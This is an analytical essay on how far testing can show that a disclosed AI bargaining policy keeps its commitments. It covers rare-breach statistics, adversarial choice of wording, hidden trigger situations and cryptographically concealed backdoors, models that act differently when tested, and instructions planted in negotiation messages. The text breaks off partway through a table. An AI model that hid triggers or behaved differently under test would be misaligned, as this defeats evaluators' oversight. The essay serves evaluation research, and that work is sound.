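# What testing can show about whether a disclosed AI policy will keep its commitments

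## What does it mean to test a disclosed policy for a commitment?

A commitment is a claim about how an agent will act in every situation of a stated kind. For example, a supplier might promise to deliver to anyone who has paid, or a union might threaten to strike at any wage below a certain figure. Other parties adjust to such claims in advance only if they believe them. Game theorists call a threat or promise credible when its audience has good reason to expect its author to carry it out. Many threats and promises are not credible on their face, because their author would do better not to carry them out when the time comes. A supplier who has already been paid saves effort by not delivering, and someone who threatened to reject a low offer only loses by rejecting it if no better one will follow.

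Law and reputation partly assure people and firms that others will keep their commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each side binds itself on condition that the other does, and of sellers who promise to match competitors' prices. AI agents allow another form of assurance because they act by running computer programs, and an agent's owner can give the other side a copy to run and examine before any deal. The copy can reveal a good deal about how the agent will act, but much less than one might hope if someone with a stake in the outcome can later choose the circumstances.

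### Policies, situations and access

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. It maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. The situation is everything the policy receives as input when it acts. In a negotiation, this includes the offer and its wording, the earlier exchanges and anything else in the context. In current AI agents, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. A policy is disclosed if outsiders can run it on situations of their choosing (query access) or can also read its weights (weight access). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as programs that parties can disclose to each other, and treats black-box queries as a form of partial transparency.

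The owner must also fix and disclose the prompt, the scaffold (the software that feeds the network its inputs and carries out its outputs), the sampling settings and the memory. Otherwise, the system tested is not the one that will later act, and the two can behave very differently. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 language models negotiate for simulated clients, each with a limit below which the model must never accept an offer. For one model, changing only the scaffold cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

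Testing a policy means running it on examples and inferring from its outputs how it acts elsewhere. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) define testing similarly and distinguish it from mathematical proof. They also warn that a policy that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

A breach is an action that violates the commitment. Networks commonly pick their actions at random from computed probabilities, so each situation s has a breach probability b(s). Testers usually draw situations from a probability distribution, called the test distribution. The breach rate p is the average of b(s) over that distribution. The worst-case breach probability is the largest b(s) among the situations that someone can bring about, and it can differ greatly from the breach rate.

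### Acting on another agent's program

The idea of relying on an opponent's program is older than modern AI. Its usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the game roughly this way in AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Taking pays better whatever the other player does, so both take and get $1 each, although each would have gotten $3 if both had given.

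Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each receives $3. If one player switches to anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched receives at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. He also proved that the same method can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player receives at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

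The device is brittle, however, because a stray space in one of the two texts is enough to turn cooperation into mutual defection, and people who write their programs independently will rarely produce identical ones. One repair is to have programs prove things about each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each copy seems to need the other's decision first. Even very short programs of this type can be hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer-checked proof to solve the open problem of what happens when this program meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

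Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, but that one can still run the network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, built a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately; otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that action. Without the chance of cooperating immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε at 5%, a chain of nested simulations between two copies ends after 20 runs on average. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then repeating the opponent's last move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility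 of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that a simulating program and a proof-seeking one can form a cooperative equilibrium with each other.

For a bargaining limit or a promise, only one side's program needs to be readable. The side that discloses in effect moves first, and the other responds to what it sees. Economists have long studied this arrangement as a Stackelberg game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds the realistic complication that simulating the other player costs money. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company named Bobble. An honest assistant earns $25,000 for each side, and a dishonest one takes $150,000, her savings and the profit together. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the assistant and learn what it will do.

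In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble supplies a dishonest assistant 7% of the time. These odds leave both sides indifferent between their options. In thousands of dollars, blind trust earns Alice an average of 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulation earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. A dishonest assistant earns Bobble 150 in the one case out of six where Alice doesn't simulate, which averages to 25, the same as an honest one. Testing therefore makes possible a deal that would otherwise have failed, but some breaches remain because testing costs money.

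That result assumes that the simulation reveals the exact action the assistant will take. If a network picks its actions at random, simulating it may reveal only its probabilities, which the owner can then adjust in their own favor. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, work through a similar loan, in which honesty gives each side $20,000 and theft costs Alice $100,000. An owner who knows that Alice sees only probabilities can lower the robot's honesty from 100% to about 83%, where Alice just breaks even by trusting it. She then never recovers the cost of the simulation, and the only equilibrium is again to refuse the loan. If Alice can also choose to trust only in part, simulation becomes useful again, because the owner loses business by lowering the robot's honesty too far. A small probability that a policy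 will break a promise may therefore be the owner's deliberate choice rather than an accident of training.

Both papers assume that the simulated program is the one that later acts. The 2023 paper concedes that the other party might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it. Testing cannot solve this problem, so everything below assumes that the disclosed policy is the one in use.

Language models can already play such games when the programs are ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 strategies written in Python and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly in up to 88% of cases, and in 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. In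 a second experiment, the models wrote programs for repeated games, saw the opponent's program from the previous round and revised their own. Their revisions nearly always responded to the opponent by countering, imitating or trying to exploit it. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote code meant to mislead a reader.

Little of this applies to a network's weights. A reader can check a rule in a line of Python such as "if the offer is below 40, reject", but a trained network has no such line. Whatever rule it follows is spread across its weights, and reading them is not enough to tell what the network will do with an offer of 30, so testers rely on running it.

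### A floor of 40

Suppose agents A and B have 100 units to divide. B makes an offer, and A accepts or rejects it. A discloses its policy and claims it will reject any offer that gives it less than 40. B controls the wording, timing and history of the offer.

If the claim is true, B does best to offer 40 and keep 60. B might prefer not to have seen the policy, since an A without a binding policy would presumably take 30 over nothing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game of this kind, in which being able to simulate the other player can leave the simulator worse off, even though simulation is free and optional.

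If B offers 30 and the policy breaches, B keeps 70. If the policy rejects the offer and that ends the talks, B gets nothing. The low offer is therefore worth 70 × b(s) to B, compared with a certain 60. B does better with the low offer only when b(s) exceeds 6/7, about 86%, so a floor that fails half the time would still deter B.

Deterrence is much weaker when B can make another offer after a rejection. If B can return with 40, which the policy accepts, at a delay cost of c, the low offer is worth 70 × b(s) + (60 − c) × (1 − b(s)) to B. This exceeds 60 when b(s) exceeds c/(10 + c). With a delay cost of 1 unit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. For an offer of x, the threshold is 60/(100 − x) if rejection is final and c/(40 − x + c) if B can return with 40.

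| Offer to A | Rejection ends the talks | B can return, c = 5 | B can return, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 98.4% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 30 | 85.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The table gives the breach probability above which B gains from making each low offer. Greedier offers are worth making at a lower breach probability, though most policies would probably accept them less often. How reliable a floor has to be therefore depends on the rules of the talks as well as on the policy, and a tester needs to know whether B can return in order to know what standard to apply.

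All these thresholds apply to b(s) in the situation B actually creates. Suppose the test distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely wordings of the offer of 30. The policy never breaches in 999 of them, and in the other, b(s) = 0.95. The breach rate p is then 0.95/1,000, or roughly 0.1%, and a hundred random tests would give a clean record (no breaches) about nine times in ten. If B picked a wording at random, the floor would deter the low offer. With a delay cost of 1, that offer would be worth 59.01 to B, less than the 60 from an honest offer of 40.

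If B knows the bad wording, B will use it. The low offer is then worth 66.5 to B even if rejection ends the talks, and 69.45 if B can return. The 0.1% figure is still correct, but it does not protect A, which counted on 40 and can now expect 28.5 in the first case and at most 30.5 in the second.

### Who shapes the situation

The adversary is whoever gains from a breach and can choose or shape the situation. In the example, that is the counterparty, B, who wants an offer below the floor to be accepted and writes the offer. With query access, B is often the tester too, and has good reason to keep quiet about any wording that works. Liu's experiment gives some evidence of how much wording matters. The models accepted deals below the client's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. An instruction planted in the opponent's message raised the rate of all breaches, including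 leaks of private information, by an average of 16 percentage points. False urgency and invented legal caps had no clear average effect. But the opponent in that study followed a script and did not look for a particular model's weak spot, so these figures are averages over a few stock tactics and provide little evidence about the worst case.

The roles are reversed when the commitment is a promise. Suppose A promises to accept any offer of 40 or more, and B spends money relying on that promise. If A's owner then hears of another partner who would leave A with 55, the owner will hope that A breaks the promise by rejecting B's offer. Tests with offers of 30 can't show whether A would do this, however many are run. The owner cannot write B's offer, but may control the policy's memory, the documents it sees and when it answers. The owner also had all of training to learn, or arrange, what makes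 the policy refuse.

Someone outside the deal may also want a breach. A broker who earns a commission only on completed deals would want A to accept 30 rather than walk away, and a competitor of B would want A to reject 40. Either might insert a sentence into a market report that the policy reads before it answers. A and B could both act in good faith and never learn why the talks went as they did.

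The worst-case breach probability for a given policy therefore depends on which parts of the situation the adversary can change. B can change the text of the offer, the owner can change memory and timing, and the broker can change a shared document. A tester who varies only the wording of offers learns about the worst case against B, but next to nothing about the worst case against the owner or the broker.

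### Why past dealings are poor evidence

A policy's past behavior shows little about whether it will carry out a threat, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. If B and everyone like B believe A's floor is 40, they all offer 40 or more, and A's record contains only accepted offers. A policy that would have accepted 30 produces the same record, as long as nobody offers less than 40.

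When two copies of Tennenholtz's program meet, their texts match and both cooperate, so the instruction to defect never runs. The logs of a million such meetings would look the same as the logs of two programs that cooperate with everyone. Yet the equilibrium depends on that unused instruction, because without it either player could defect without being punished.

The low offers that appear in the record are not a random sample. Some come from people who had not heard of the floor, and others from people who had reason to think their particular approach would work. The record contains better evidence about promises, because they fall due in the ordinary course of business, but most fall due when nobody stands to gain much by breaking them. A disclosed policy has an advantage over a reputation here, because testers can offer 30 to a copy as often as they like, in any wording they can think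 of, without waiting for a B who dares to make the offer.

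## How much does a clean test record prove?

Suppose a tester draws n low offers independently from the test distribution, makes each offer once to A's policy and sees no breach. A policy with breach rate p passes one such test with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

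Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. For A's policy, 10,000 clean tests put p at 0.03% or less, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

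A short clean record proves less than it seems to. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three only puts an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's rate, which is twelve times the old rate. An agent as dangerous as the old one would produce the same clean record 78% of the time.

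### Exact and Bayesian intervals

If the tester sees k breaches in n tests, the exact upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer breaches would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the rule of three again. In 10,000 tests, one breach raises the upper limit from 0.030% to 0.047%, and ten raise it to 0.170%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% in each tail, so its lower limit is the p at which k or more breaches have a probability of 2.5%. Three breaches in 10,000 tests give an interval from 0.006% to 0.088%.

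The more familiar error bar, 1.96 times the standard error, is useless for a clean record because it shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right, which would imply there is no uncertainty left. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide for most purposes and prefer a Bayesian one, but someone about to rely on a commitment may not mind the extra width.

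The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over p. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, k breaches in n tests lead to a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. After a clean record, p lies below about 3/(n + 1) with 95% probability, and the next random test will show a breach with probability 1/(n + 2). The 3/(n + 1) limit is almost the same as the rule of three, but it depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on the old contrast agent lowered it from 1.8% to 0.11%. They recommend such informed priors, but this advice probably suits a hospital better than a negotiation, where the policy's owner gains from an optimistic prior and the other side has no reason to share it.

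They also warn that using an upper limit is not always cautious. Suppose B has seen 20 clean tests, will pick a wording at random from the same distribution, and can return with 40 after a refusal, at a delay cost of 1. B then gains from offering 30 if the breach probability exceeds 9.1%. The 95% upper limit is 13.9%, so B would offer 30 if it used that limit as its estimate. But the Bayesian average is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is below the threshold, so B does better to offer 40.

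### New situations or repeated runs

If a policy randomises, repeated runs in one situation estimate b(s), the chance of a breach in that situation, while runs across many situations estimate p, the overall chance of a breach. Testers can easily confuse the two. Suppose a tester draws 100 wordings, runs the policy 100 times on each and sees no breach. These 10,000 clean runs only limit p to about 3%, because b(s) could be 1 for a few wordings and 0 for the rest. In that case, the last 99 runs on each wording add no information to the first.

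Real models often come close to this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On about 80% of problems, a given model passed all five attempts or failed all five. For predicting performance on new problems, intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been.

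With N situations and R runs in each, the variance of the estimate of p is

σ²/N + μ/(NR)

where σ² is the variance of b(s) across situations and μ is the average of b(s)(1 − b(s)). The second term depends only on the total number of runs. The first falls only when the tester adds situations. For a fixed number of runs, the best plan is therefore to run each new situation once, as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives. Take the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely wordings, one of which has b(s) = 0.95. A tester with 1,000 runs who draws a wording afresh each time has a 61% chance of seeing a breach. One who draws ten wordings and runs each 100 times has a 1% chance.

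Repeating runs of the same situation becomes worthwhile when new situations are expensive enough to write. If a new situation costs c times as much as a run, Zhou and colleagues put the best number of runs per situation at √(cμ/σ²). On their benchmark, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were best when a new problem cost about 88 runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested a similar way of dividing the budget on a question-answering benchmark. Spending first on new questions and then, when those ran out, on new versions of the prompt roughly halved the error.

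Repeats are useful when b(s) is in doubt, and the bargaining example needs few of them. If rejection ends the talks, B gains from offering 30 only where b(s) exceeds 86%, and two clean runs rule that out at 95% confidence. If B can return at a delay cost of 1, the threshold falls to 9.1%, and ruling that out takes 32 clean runs. A sensible tester would use most of the runs to try new situations once each and keep some back to rerun any situation that produced a breach. The run that revealed the breach should not count towards the estimate of b(s), because that breach is why the tester chose the situation.

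Sometimes the tester can skip the repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reading the model's probabilities directly when its answer is a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. If A's policy answers "accept" or "reject" without reasoning first, a single reading of those probabilities gives b(s). Miller advises against turning down the randomness during testing to avoid repeats. With no randomness, such a policy always picks its likelier answer, so a wording with b(s) = 0.4 would never show a breach.

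### Stopping early

Testers need fewer runs if they check results as they arrive. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester compares two hypotheses, such as breach rates of 10% and 20%. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far under the two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit chosen beforehand. For these example rates, *AgentAssay* (2026) gives about 109 runs for a test of fixed size and an average of about 52 for Wald's test if the true rate is 10%.

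Even so, telling two nearby rates apart is expensive. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, states the classical lower bound. Suppose the tester wants to certify the policy with probability at least 1 − γ if its rate equals a reference p₀, and with probability at most β if its rate is p₀ + δ. At the reference rate, the expected number of runs is at least

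D(1 − γ, β) / D(p₀, p₀ + δ)

where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily one can tell an event of probability x from one of probability y. For a small gap δ, the denominator is roughly δ²/(2p₀(1 − p₀)), so halving the gap quadruples the cost. In Singh's example the reference is 0.45, the gap is 0.01, 1 − γ is 0.95 and β is 0.00625. The test then takes about 22,942 runs on average.

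A policy that never breaches takes far fewer runs to certify. When p₀ = 0, the denominator is close to the gap δ, so the number of runs needed grows only as 1/δ, as in the rule of three. About 3,000 clean runs exclude a breach rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence. Distinguishing a breach rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes at least 8,600 runs on average, with a 5% risk of error either way.

Wald's method requires a stopping rule fixed in advance. A tester who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every run, and stops when it looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the tester stops. These methods can be understood as betting. The tester starts with one unit of money and, before each run, bets that it will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the breach rate were q. If the breach rate is q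 or more, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the breach rate is below q. A tester who stakes everything each time reaches 20 units after about 3/q clean runs, which is the rule of three again, but loses all the money if a single run has a breach. A tester who stakes less can continue after a breach but needs more clean runs to reach 20.

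### Correlation, scoring and repairs

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes independent runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme counterexample, in which one hidden variable, set once for a whole series of attempts, decides whether they all succeed. Something similar would happen if A's policy breached only when its memory contained a certain note. A tester who loaded one memory and made 10,000 offers would have tested only one memory. The paper also shows how much the risk depends on what carries over between attempts. In its example, an AI agent must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task, and it failed ten out of ten tests at each step. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completion stays below 1% for 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that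 bound holds for only 10 attempts. A floor that B can wear down through a series of small concessions is more like the second case.

Milder correlation is common, because testers often build many offers from a few scenarios. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times the naive one, which is equivalent to having a ninth of the data. That correction doesn't work on a clean record, because it estimates the correlation from differences between scores, and a clean record has none. The safe course is to count scenarios instead of offers. If a tester builds 10,000 offers from 200 independently drawn scenarios, the limit on p is 1.5%.

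Scoring can also go wrong. Someone has to decide whether "30 could work if you cover the shipping" is an acceptance, and testers often leave such decisions to another language model. If the scorer misses half of all breaches, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it always misses one kind of breach, the tests put no limit on that kind. High agreement with human scorers offers little reassurance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests run directly on a model's scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people score a random subset and using their scores to correct the rest. But when breaches are very rare, the subset will usually contain none, so it can't show how many the scorer misses. Testers could instead plant known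 breaches among the transcripts. If the scorer catches all of 300 planted breaches, it probably misses no more than 1% of similar ones.

If tests reveal a breach and the owner retrains the policy, the rule of three does not apply to the new version's results on the same tests, because the owner chose that version in light of them. In the extreme case, the owner could add a list of the tested offers with instructions to reject them. A repair can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. After a repair, the count of tests passed without a breach therefore restarts from zero, with new draws.

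If the owner keeps retraining until a version passes, one may eventually pass by chance, even if every version gets newly drawn tests. Suppose each of 20 versions breaches often enough that it would pass a new set of tests only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep 95% confidence over 20 attempts, the tester has to raise the upper bound on the breach rate from 3/n to about 6/n, so the tester needs to know how many attempts the owner made.

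### Very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software have long known that clean test records have limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

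Testers might try to establish reliability sooner by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet its reliability target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each further gain in reliability takes longer.

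Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no information about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. The same test can justify much more confidence only if the observer was already confident beforehand, based on evidence about how the program was built.

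This argument depends partly on how slow and expensive testing is, and bargaining policies are quicker and less expensive to test than flight controllers. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. At one cent a run, 3 million tests of A's policy would cost $30,000, though testing to a limit of one in a billion would still cost $30 million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever meant to set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then mattered more. More runs do not remove such doubts. If there is a 1% chance that the scorer cannot detect the breaches that matter, most of that 1% remains after a billion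 clean runs.

### What the bound asserts

The rule of three applies to one policy and one distribution of situations, both fixed before testing. If the policy's breach rate under that distribution exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule approximates as 3/n, then n independent, correctly scored draws will all be clean less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence level describes how often the method avoids certifying a policy that bad, not the probability that this policy's rate is below 3/n, which would require a prior. The bound does not limit b(s) in any particular situation or cover offers that an interested party picks. If the owner changes the prompt, or the offers start to come from a different market, the old record bounds a rate that no longer applies.

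## Why does a clean record lose its force when someone else picks the situation?

Random tests limit only the breach rate, which in symbols is

p = Σ P(s) b(s)

The sum runs over all situations s, and P(s) is the probability that the testers draw s. In the earlier example of 1,000 wordings, b(s) was 0.95 for the wording B would pick, although p was only about 0.1%. How well a clean record protects A therefore depends on how much B's choice of situations differs from the testers'.

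### Carrying a guarantee over to other situations

Suppose B draws situations from its own distribution Q, and no situation is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Then Q(s) ≤ M P(s) for every s, and B's breach rate satisfies

Σ Q(s) b(s) ≤ M Σ P(s) b(s) = M p

Suppose 3 million clean tests have put p at one in a million or less. With M = 1,000, B's breach rate is at most 0.1%. M would be 1,000 if, for example, B used only a particular thousandth of the wordings in the test distribution and picked among them at random. If all the policy's breaches lie in that thousandth, B's rate is exactly 1,000 times p, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions.

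The floor would still deter B if M were 1,000. When B can return with 40 at a delay cost of 1, offering 30 first benefits B only if the breach probability exceeds 9.1%, so the floor would deter B for any M up to about 91,000.

But B may settle on a single situation. Then Q(s) = 1 for that situation, and M = 1/P(s). With a billion equally likely wordings, M is a billion and M p is 1,000, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. If the testers' distribution never produces the situation, P(s) = 0 and no finite M exists.

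For a single situation s, the bound is b(s) ≤ p/P(s). After n clean tests, p is at most about 3/n, so this limit falls below 9.1% only if n P(s), the number of times the testers expect to draw s, is at least 33. Testing s directly would take 32 clean runs. Unless the testers can assume something about how b(s) varies between situations, the guarantee about the average therefore gives A almost no information about a given situation beyond what the testers could learn by trying it.

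### One bad wording in a billion

Suppose A's policy accepts 30 under one of a billion wordings and rejects it under all the others. A tester who tries a million different wordings has a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one. For a 95% chance, the tester needs to try 950 million. Choosing the wordings cleverly doesn't help if each is equally likely to be the bad one and all the rejections look alike, because each rejection then rules out only one wording.

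Similar limits apply to ordinary computer programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that returns 0 within three steps on every input except one, and runs forever on that one. Another program counts down from a number d and then performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If a tester fixes a finite set of inputs or a time limit in advance, some program of one of these kinds will pass the test and still misbehave. Like the countdown program, a bargaining policy could hold its floor for fifty rounds and drop it in the fifty-first.

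Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly such exceptions can mislead a tester. The model in question misbehaves only in certain trigger situations, and its outputs everywhere else match those of a safe model exactly. Triggers have a probability of at most ε in the tests and at least δ in real use. L is the difference in expected loss between triggers and other situations, so L = 1 if the model always breaches on triggers and never elsewhere. A passive tester draws m independent situations from the test distribution and then estimates the risk in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is no smaller than

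(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

In the example above, ε is one in a billion and m is a million. If B always uses the bad wording, δ = 1, and the formula gives an error of about 0.25. The actual error is larger. The true breach rate is either 0 or 1, and both policies almost always produce the same clean record, so the tester's best answer is one half, which is off by one half either way.

An adaptive tester chooses each situation in light of the earlier answers and may go outside the test distribution. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every new situation has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the tester has seen so far. The expected error is then at least

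(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This result is much weaker because ε has replaced δ. With ε at one in a billion, a tester who always answers "zero" is wrong by only about one in a billion on average. Real use would normally hit the triggers as rarely as the tests do, so large losses require an adversary who knows where the triggers are, such as a B who has found the bad wording or an owner who put it there. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide an exception that no feasible number of queries would reveal but that the holder of a secret key can trigger at will.

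These are worst-case constructions, and Srivastava states that they do not show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. In a real network, similar wordings often get similar responses, so a search can use the responses to some wordings to choose which to try next.

Srivastava's result for weight access is more hopeful, but it relies on a strong assumption. The tester has a probe, a detector that reads the network's internals and flags trigger situations. If the probe flags a share α₁ of the triggers and correctly passes a share α₀ of the other situations, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the risk in real use to within an error e, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to sample

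(18/(γ²e²)) ln(12/η)

situations from real use and as many from the test distribution. With γ = 0.5, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 158,000 of each, however rare the triggers are in the tests.

The tester has to know α₀ and α₁ to apply the method. Measuring α₁ requires known triggers, and a tester with a clean record has none. The tester could train triggers into a copy of the network, but the probe might catch those and miss the owner's. The method also needs a sample of situations from real use, which doesn't exist when B has yet to write the offer. A tester who had such a sample could run the policy on it and get the same accuracy from about 740 runs, without any probe.

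### Rare failures can lie close to ordinary inputs

One might hope that one-in-a-million breaches occur only in bizarre situations, which A could recognise and refuse to deal with. Earlier research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt this. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied what happens when random noise changes every number in a picture. The noise in each number is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the network gets a fraction μ of the noisy pictures wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest failure is at most

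−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The bound follows from a theorem about Gaussian distributions and holds for any network.

For μ = one in a million, the distance is 4.75σ. The noise typically moves a picture by σ√n in n dimensions, which is 100σ when n is 10,000. A typical noisy picture is therefore at least 21 times closer to a failure than to the picture it came from. This happens because, in many dimensions, nearly all the noisy pictures lie close to the surface of a sphere around the original, and most of that surface lies close to any given equator. A set of failures that covers even a small part of the sphere therefore comes near most of the rest.

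More testing raises the limit on the distance only slowly. Showing that μ is at most one in a billion, rather than one in a million, takes a thousand times as many clean tests but raises the limit only from 4.75σ to 6σ.

Ford and colleagues found that real classifiers came close to this limit. In one example, they added noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda, and the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. A directed search found a version that the network misclassified the same way at a distance of 0.189 from the original, about 166 times closer than the typical noisy version.

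B can't add small amounts of noise to an offer, because text consists of separate words. But McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, leads to a similar conclusion for discrete choices. Suppose a long draft contract has 1,000 places where either of two equivalent phrases would do, and A's policy wrongly accepts one in a million of the possible drafts. Turning a randomly chosen draft into one of those takes, on average, at most about 83 changes of phrase, whereas two random drafts differ in about 500 places. Each change could look innocent. But B can't learn from either result which changes to make, so a nearby breach can still be hard to find.

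### Talks that last several rounds

In a longer negotiation, both sides produce the history that the policy sees. A's policy is the same in the tests and in the real talks, so only the partner's moves differ, and M for a whole conversation is at most the product of the ratios for each round. If each of B's moves is at most twice as likely as it would be from the testers' scripted partner, M can reach 1,024 after ten rounds. If each is at most four times as likely, M can reach about a million, and a breach rate of one in a million in the tests no longer guarantees anything. If B can make even one move that the script never makes, there is no bound. Tests against a script therefore mostly sample conversations that B has no reason to steer towards.

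Experiments in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show how much the partner can matter. Language models tried to buy 128 products from a seller played by another model, in negotiations of at most six rounds. Each buyer had a secret budget it was not supposed to exceed. The researchers then kept the products and budgets the same but told the seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The table gives the percentage of negotiations in which the buyer offered more than its budget.

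| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10.4 | 7.8 | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to bargain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
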